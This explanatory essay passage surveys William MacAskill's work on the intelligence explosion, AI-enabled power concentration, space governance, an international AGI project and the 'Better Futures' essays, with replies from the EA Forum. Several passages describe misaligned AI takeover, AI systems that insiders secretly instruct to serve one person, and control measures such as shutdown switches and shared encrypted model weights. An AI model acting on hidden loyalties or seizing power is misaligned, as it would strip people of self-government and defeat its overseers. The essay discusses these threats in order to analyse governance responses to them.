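MacAskill still thinks the software loop deserves more attention, because it could start so soon. But AI progress could slow down. MacAskill and Moorhouse warned in 2025 that the returns to scaling up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, seemed to be diminishing faster than before. More of the gains were coming from training models to reason, and those gains would eventually have to slow to the rate at which computing power grows.

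Faster progress in AI could come from more computing power or from people's good ideas, so it wouldn't by itself show that a software loop had begun. It would also be weak evidence about fields where experiments are slow. The rapid rise in FrontierMath scores fits the prediction that mathematics would be among the first fields to speed up, but nobody doubted that mathematics could do without laboratories, so the scores don't show whether fields that need them would speed up too.

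### The grand challenges

A grand challenge, in MacAskill and Moorhouse's sense, is a development whose handling significantly affects how well present and future lives go. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that a change of 0.1% in the expected value of the future could count, so the term covers much more than existential risk. The list includes:

- AI takeover
- new weapons, such as engineered pathogens and swarms of insect-sized drones
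- extreme concentration of power, and value lock-in
- the rights and welfare of digital minds
- the ownership of space
- competition that rewards recklessness
- damage to people's ability to reason together
- discoveries that nobody has yet imagined

It also includes opportunities, such as sharing enormous wealth or using AI to broker agreements between rivals.

MacAskill thinks the danger of a small group seizing power is roughly as great as that of a misaligned AI takeover. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. An AI army and bureaucracy loyal to one person would remove that check. Democracies would be vulnerable too, because insiders could hide secret instructions in military AI, or a leading company could build its own robot army. An industrial explosion might also favour authoritarian countries, which can force their citizens to save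 and invest the savings in more factories.

MacAskill and Moorhouse want democracies to spread data centres and the chip supply chain among themselves. They also want developers to decide in advance what an AI should do if a president gives it an order that may violate the constitution. AI researchers could refuse as a group to work for companies that cross certain lines, but they would have to organise soon, because they will lose most of their leverage once AI can do their jobs.

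Expanding into space could make a brief lead permanent. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so whoever first built industry beyond Earth could dominate everyone else without attacking anyone. "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" compares this to Russia, which expanded its territory about 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better military technology, and still benefits from that expansion. The paper also calculates that the Sun emits enough energy in less than a minute to accelerate ten billion one-kilogram probes, about one for every galaxy we could reach, to 99% of the speed of light. If star systems are easy to defend, the first settlers might keep them forever.

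They propose that missions beyond the Solar System should require broad international consent, and that limits on claiming resources in space could take effect once the space economy reaches, say, 1% of the size of Earth's. They expected major new space agreements by around 2027, and the last significant treaty has lasted nearly 60 years. A treaty can't physically stop a country that has already pulled far ahead, but it might give other countries a clear reason to intervene before then.

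### What can wait for superintelligence

An obvious objection to preparing for all this is that people should work only on alignment, because a misaligned superintelligence would take over and the other challenges wouldn't matter, while an aligned one could solve them for us.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. They see little point in searching by hand for drugs that AI will soon find much faster, and limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technology that reshapes people's preferences. But other problems will arise before superintelligence can help. Someone could seize power using AI that is very capable but not yet superintelligent, and would then control a later superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than AI takeover, because AI systems can take over more easily with help from people who already have power.

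Some opportunities also close early. While nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence, the United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of getting all of them. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to share. This is a strong argument for an early agreement, but an agreement helps only if the winner can't later ignore it, and MacAskill admits that making such promises credible would be very hard.

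People can also affect how soon AI advice becomes useful, and who gets it. Governments could change the rules that keep civil servants from using the best models. Companies could design AI advisers that encourage politicians to reflect and don't flatter them. Leaders could agree in advance on a warning sign, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers, so that they don't treat each advance as another small step.

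The paper suggests that speeding up algorithmic progress now could make the explosion more gradual, because AI would have fewer improvements left to find all at once. But it might also start the explosion sooner, before anyone has finished the other preparations.

### A satellite consortium as a model for AGI

MacAskill also asked what institution could build AGI without giving one country unchecked power. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), he and Rose Hadshar, a Forethought researcher, proposed Intelsat as a precedent. It was an international organisation that built and ran a global network of communications satellites. Forethought presents the model as a way to treat AGI as commercial infrastructure rather than as a weapon or a science project.

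In 1962 the United States led in communications satellites and could have built a network alone. But it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and wanted to prevent an AT&T monopoly that would have neglected poor countries, so Congress created a company, COMSAT, to work with other nations. In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim agreement. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to develop the technology. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing.

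Intelsat members' votes depended on how much they used the network. The United States started with 60.1% and could never fall below 50.5%, so nothing could pass without it. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed another 12.5% of the votes, which meant winning over some European members. For some of these decisions, the requirement dropped to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%, so Europe couldn't block those decisions forever. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40% and provided for COMSAT to hand over management. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

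MacAskill and Hadshar conclude from this that a dominant country may accept partners if it keeps most of the control, that a small group can reach an agreement within two years, and that an interim deal can postpone the hardest disputes. They add that governments can use such a project to choose which version of a technology gets built, as the United States did when it pushed for satellites that could serve poor countries cheaply.

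They acknowledge that AGI would have far more military importance, that governments have been less involved in its development, and that the United States depends on Dutch and Taiwanese companies for chips. They think this dependence could help by giving allies more bargaining power.

The comparison seems weakest on the interim deal. Europeans accepted American control in the 1960s partly because everyone expected the American lead to shrink before they renegotiated. In an intelligence explosion, the leader might pull further ahead every month. MacAskill and Hadshar note that growing dominance could make the United States less willing to offer such a deal, but it would also give allies less reason to trust a promise to renegotiate.

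A commenter on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* argued on the EA Forum that a multinational project would struggle to stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone might make it undesirable.

MacAskill tried to deal with both problems in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply. He leaves Taiwan out to make it easier for China to join later.

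The United States would hold 52% of the votes and could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders. With nine founders, the United States would have to persuade five others. Forethought says the core idea is to give other countries real influence over a few decisions while the United States runs the project day to day.

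The founders would also hold parts of the encrypted model and have access to switches that could shut down the data centres, half of which would be in the United States. These measures are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project once it has AGI. They might also limit theft, though spies could target nine governments instead of one.

MacAskill favours a coalition of democracies partly because each member would fear domination by the others and insist on safeguards. In his 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said many people who worry about existential risk would prefer a very small number of powerful actors, perhaps just one, to guide the world through the danger. He thinks any single actor would probably have the wrong moral views, even after reflection.

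Yet his proposal would also concentrate power, since members would have to ban all frontier training outside the project. He wants the project to have at least a temporary monopoly so that it can slow down during the intelligence explosion, and he writes that even being able to pause for a few months at a time "could be hugely valuable". The project would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen, to get far enough ahead to slow down safely. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, and would gladly give up that time for more control over its development.

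He calls the plan tentative and says many of its details are surely wrong. He worries that bureaucracy or concentrated power could make it worse than well-regulated private development. He published it in January 2026 in case a sudden political change made such a project possible, and did not then plan to pursue that line of research further.

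## Why does he say survival is not enough, and what does he ask of effective altruists?

Most of the grand challenges could go badly without killing anyone. In *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays, two of them written with Moorhouse, MacAskill argues that humanity could survive this century and still lose most of the future's potential value. When he announced the series in Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, he said it had taken about eight years, so the idea dates to around 2017, well before he came to expect AGI soon.

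### Survival multiplied by value

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) estimates the expected value of the future by multiplying two numbers, Surviving and Flourishing. Surviving is the probability that we avoid a near-total loss of value this century, and Flourishing is the expected value of the future if we do.

As an illustration, MacAskill assumes an 80% chance of survival and a surviving future worth 10% of the best feasible one. The expected value is then 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Certain survival would raise this to 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Making the surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 0.8, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much. Even improving the surviving future's value from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing every risk to survival.

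The ratio is very sensitive to the inputs. With 95% and 5% it is 361, but with 99% and 1% it is 9,801. In the LessWrong discussion of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill put the risk a little below 20%, and the essays put the value of a surviving future at 5% to 10%. With a 20% risk and a value of 5%, the ratio is 76. In *What We Owe the Future* he had put that value below 1%, which would make the ratio about 400 or more, so the gap between the two problems is much smaller on his later figures.

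These ratios compare the value of solving each problem completely, which nobody can do. They don't measure which problem is easier to work on. In the first example, one percentage point of Flourishing is worth eight points of Surviving, so anyone who can raise Surviving by nine points with the effort it takes to raise Flourishing by one should work on Surviving. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his view, and it is why he claims only that the two kinds of work are roughly comparable in value.

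He replies that most people already want to avoid catastrophe, so the wider world neglects flourishing more than survival. He adds that a world that only just escapes extinction is probably badly coordinated, so the futures people save may be worse than average.

### Why the target might be narrow

Most of the argument depends on that 10%. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure value with gambles. If a future is worth 10% of the best feasible one, then an 11% chance of the best, with extinction otherwise, is better than that future for certain. They admit this is hard to believe about what they call common-sense utopia. In that future, a hundred billion people live free and wonderfully happy lives, war is over, Earth is a natural paradise and animals hardly suffer.

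But a utopia like that could contain a terrible mistake that nobody living in it notices, as most past societies did. Suppose most minds are digital. If people own them as they own software, most of the population may have far worse lives than they could have had. If digital minds get the vote instead, they may soon outvote humans and take control of society, which would be a disaster if human values are especially important. The authors argue that often no option is safe on every reasonable moral view.

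They illustrate this with a model in which a future's value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average future scores about 0.03, while a future better than 99.9% of the others scores 0.48, so the average is worth about 6.5% as much. The result depends on the factors being independent. If a single cause, such as how wise a society is, moved all five together, the average would be worth about 17% as much as the 99.9th-percentile future.

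They also consider the possible theories of value. Under total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, value grows roughly in proportion to resources. There are 20 billion galaxies within reach, so a perfect society that never left the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible.

An obvious way out is to put a ceiling on value. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, humanity's contribution is so small that value still rises almost in proportion to resources. If it applies only to what humanity adds, much depends on whether one subtracts bads from goods before or after applying the ceiling. If goods and bads each have their own ceiling, a civilisation spread over 10^22 stars could lose half its value because one part in 10^22 went to something bad. The target is wide only if one subtracts the bads before applying the ceiling. That also has an odd result,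 since a million galaxies of misery, exactly balanced by good ones, would be no better than extinction, but adding one happy solar system would make the whole future mostly great.

The authors themselves raise the most serious objection I can find, which concerns what to do when unsure which theory is right. Suppose someone divides their confidence equally between three theories, two of which value common-sense utopia at 0.8 and the third at 0.0001. The average is 0.53, which makes common-sense utopia more than half as good as the best future.

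MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that this way of averaging assumes the difference in value between extinction and the best future is the same on every theory. If astronomers discovered that the universe was a billion times larger, a theory on which size matters would lose almost all its influence over decisions about things of a known size, which seems absurd. That is a good reason to reject simple averaging. But the two alternatives they find more plausible lead to different conclusions about whether to take a large gamble on the best future or play safe, and they don't claim to have settled the matter. The ratio of 36 falls to 4 if the value of a surviving future is 50% instead of 10%.

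### Would people aim at it anyway?

A narrow target is not a big problem if people are aiming at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, yet aeroplanes are common because people set out to build them. People might likewise converge on good values, especially with superintelligent advisers to help them think.

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that enough people would. Much of today's moral agreement concerns things like health and wealth, which are useful for almost any goal, and people whose views are close now may end up far apart as those views develop. Like politicians, people may also want advisers who help them pursue the views they already have. Wealth might not make them altruistic either. At a 5% return, the world's billionaires would earn about $800 billion a year, but they give away around $50 billion.

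If there are objective moral truths, they may be so alien that people who learn them don't care about them. If there are none, it is hard to see why different people would reach the same conclusions after reflection. Even two committed utilitarians would still have to agree on exactly which experiences are most worth creating.

The authors are more hopeful about trade. People who want a common-sense utopia could take the Milky Way while total utilitarians took every other galaxy, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. But trade works badly between groups that each want all the galaxies for different purposes. It also requires many groups to have some power, which is one reason MacAskill worries so much about dictatorship.

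Another danger is that someone could threaten to create suffering unless others met their demands. If bads count a hundred times as much as goods, using 1% of resources to carry out the worst threats would make the future bad overall. MacAskill and Moorhouse still think the most likely route to a mostly great future is for some people to aim at the good and trade with everyone else.

### Would any of it last?

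MacAskill argues that preventing extinction affects the distant future less than it seems to, because other civilisations might replace ours. He is answering critics, who often say that the effects of trying to improve the distant future will fade, except when the effort prevents extinction. He expects that another species would rebuild civilisation on Earth, and even if none did, he gives about even odds that aliens would settle our part of the universe. If these replacements would be as good as we are, preventing extinction might be worth 75% less than it first appears.

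An AI takeover would replace one civilisation with another, so anyone who calls it a loss is already judging one of them to be better. This is a good reply to people who work on takeover while insisting that nobody can predict the quality of the far future. But it only shows that their position is inconsistent, and they could resolve that by becoming less confident that takeover would be a loss.

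MacAskill's argument that a regime could entrench itself depends on AGI. A government could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, store copies of it in many places, and periodically bring back the original to check that its successors hadn't drifted. Rulers might live indefinitely, or design a population that approved of them. A regime wouldn't need all of this at the start. If it were secure for ten years, it could use that time to make itself secure for another twenty, and then forty, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity".

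He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future could be, mostly through things other than extinction or AI takeover. The mechanisms are plausible if AGI arrives, but they explain why a choice might last without showing which choice to make. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, a largely sympathetic review, finds the central argument surprisingly robust but criticizes excessive speculation about how the future will go.

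### Viatopia and AI character

MacAskill proposes aiming for viatopia, a state of society that can guide itself towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Aiming directly at the best future would be a mistake if almost nobody can say what it looks like. He suggests viatopia would have very low existential risk, many moral views flourishing side by side, many futures still open, and careful reflection before major decisions.

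Viatopia partly answers an objection in Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents*, which criticizes a mathematical theory of value that MacAskill built to fit his moral intuitions. The critique compares him to the thinkers Karl Popper attacked for believing that a powerful enough theory could settle questions people have to work out for themselves. Viatopia leaves those questions to the people involved, but it can't be completely neutral, because somebody still has to decide which views may flourish and what counts as careful reflection.

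Through his work on AI character, MacAskill is trying to build some of this into AI systems. Developers write specifications for how their models should behave, and he asks how far an AI should follow instructions, refusing only harmful ones, and how far it should have a virtuous character of its own. In *Better Futures*, he wants advanced AI to have good, reflective values and to accept human correction. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, he also discussed improving these specifications for ethical reasoning and making AI systems risk-averse. An AI that preferred a small certain reward to a gamble on a large one would presumably have less reason to try to seize power.

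This is in tension with keeping the future open. If billions of people take advice from a few models, whoever writes their specifications will influence the moral views people end up with, even if the models only encourage them to reflect.

### A third way for effective altruism

In October 2025 MacAskill published a long post on the EA Forum about what this means for effective altruism. AI safety had become a field with its own institutions, and its campus groups were often displacing EA ones. Some people thought effective altruism had served its purpose by noticing AI early and could fade away. Others wanted it to return to global health, animal welfare and effective giving.

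MacAskill rejected both. His third way was for the movement to take on the mission of making the transition to a post-AGI society go well, as a major focus but far from the only one. This would add causes such as AI welfare and character, AI-driven persuasion, coups carried out with AI, the preservation of democracy, space governance, and AI that helps people reason and cooperate. He gave some rough targets:

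- **Teaching:** 30% or more of the curriculum on causes beyond AI safety, biorisk, animal welfare and global health.
- **Online debate:** about half on making the transition go well.
- **People:** 15% working mainly on causes outside the classic ones, rising to 30% or more, with at least half considering a move within a few years.

He thought the new causes were at least as important as technical alignment and biorisk combined, and far more neglected. Some employers would pay a new AI safety researcher around $1 million a year, including equity, while public campaigners were paid much less and got a lot more hate. But he conceded that the new fields had few organisations that could hire people. He expected most people to pursue other careers for now and switch when the fields were ready, much as with AI takeover and biorisk around 2014.

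MacAskill also thought the movement had become intellectually adrift, and he partly blamed a "PR mentality" that had lingered since the 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major EA donor. People had begun asking what was good for the EA brand rather than which ideas were true, important and under-appreciated. He thought this had failed even as public relations, and that the movement would be controversial whatever it said. David Moss replied that suppressing ideas is corrosive but that EA should pay more attention to how it words them, and MacAskill agreed. Charlie Guthmann complained that the movement still had no political structure for holding people to account after FTX.

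Some people had described MacAskill as switching from EA to AI. He replied, "I haven't switched my focus away from EA at all." He sees AI as a set of predictions that matter for almost every cause, including global poverty, and he thinks following EA principles means changing priorities when the world changes. He said his present focus was for the next five years, after which he would reassess.

### How the movement answered

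Nick Laing wrote one of the most popular replies. He liked the proposal but thought MacAskill should have judged the movement by what it gets done rather than by its ideas. GiveWell had just raised a record $310 million from donors other than Open Philanthropy, and campaigners had made impressive progress against factory farming. Laing also warned against moving people to the next cause too quickly once they had built skills and contacts.

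MacAskill replied that he hadn't meant to assess the whole movement, and that he valued new ideas only because they help people do more good. He expected more change in the next two decades than in the last couple of centuries, so he would be very surprised if today's priorities stayed right throughout. His reply answers the charge that he cares too much about ideas, but Laing's warning about switching still applies, especially to people leaving work with measurable results for fields that barely exist.

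Another commenter, idea21, made a related case for global health. Ordinary members can see that a little of their money relieves suffering in poor countries, but on AI they have to trust the brilliance of leaders whose success they can't judge. MacAskill doesn't really deal with this in his post. He says, correctly, that thinking about AI could help the global poor, but donors would find that benefit just as hard to check.

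RobertM, who thinks AI takeover is much more likely than MacAskill does, argued that superintelligence would take control of the future from humans, for good or ill. Work on democracy or AI character would then matter mainly if it made a friendly superintelligence more likely. Toby Ord disagreed that a high risk of takeover settles the question. If there is a 90% chance of takeover, and a 90% chance of wasting the future even without one, the chance of a near-best future is 1%. Eliminating either danger raises it to 10%, but halving both raises it to about 30% and is probably easier.

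MacAskill agreed and gave an example less favourable to his side. If the risk of takeover is 90% and a future without takeover would still lose half its value, eliminating takeover would raise the future's expected value from 5% to 50%, while halving both problems would raise it to 41%. He still thought the mixed strategy looked strong, because halving two problems is usually easier than eliminating one.

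Wei Dai, who once worked in cryptography research, doubted that the new problems could be solved without a decades-long pause in AI development. AI welfare, for example, may require an understanding of consciousness. He feared that a movement built around these problems would become overconfident in its solutions and make a pause harder. MacAskill said he favoured slowing down too, but thought that stretching the intelligence explosion from six months to a year would help at least as much as stretching it from one decade to two, and would be far easier.

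Wei Dai replied that this may fail if several problems must all be solved. In his example, each problem starts with a 50% chance of being solved, and each further period of delay halves its chance of failure. For a single problem, the first period adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success and the second adds only 12.5. For four problems that must all be solved, the first period adds about 25 points and the second about 27. This is a strong reply, because MacAskill himself argues that the target is narrow on the grounds that many things must go right at once.

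MacAskill accepted that his causes would achieve less if AGI is only three years away. But he doubted that people could make the most difference in that scenario, because events would be chaotic and a movement would have little time to grow. He added that short timelines also weaken the case for training more safety researchers, since university groups recruit people of about 20, who typically need three years before they contribute much to AI safety. Yarrow, another commenter, made the opposite objection, putting the chance of AGI within seven years well below 0.1%. Yarrow was right that some predictions about AI had failed badly, but forecasters have underestimated AI so much since then that such confidence is very hard to defend.

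### Paying for AI labour

MacAskill also predicted in his post that money would become more useful. Donors with stakes in AI companies were likely to give billions of dollars, but money can't easily replace skilled people. Once AI can do a job, an organisation will be able to buy as much of that labour as it can afford without recruiting anyone.

He took this further in Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), an October podcast with his colleague Mia Taylor. They discussed the case for using donations to buy AI labour during an intelligence explosion, and for wealthy donors letting others direct much of their giving. In 2020 he had also wanted donors to consider saving for better opportunities and better-informed successors, but he was then thinking of waiting for as long as centuries, whereas the intelligence explosion could be only years away.
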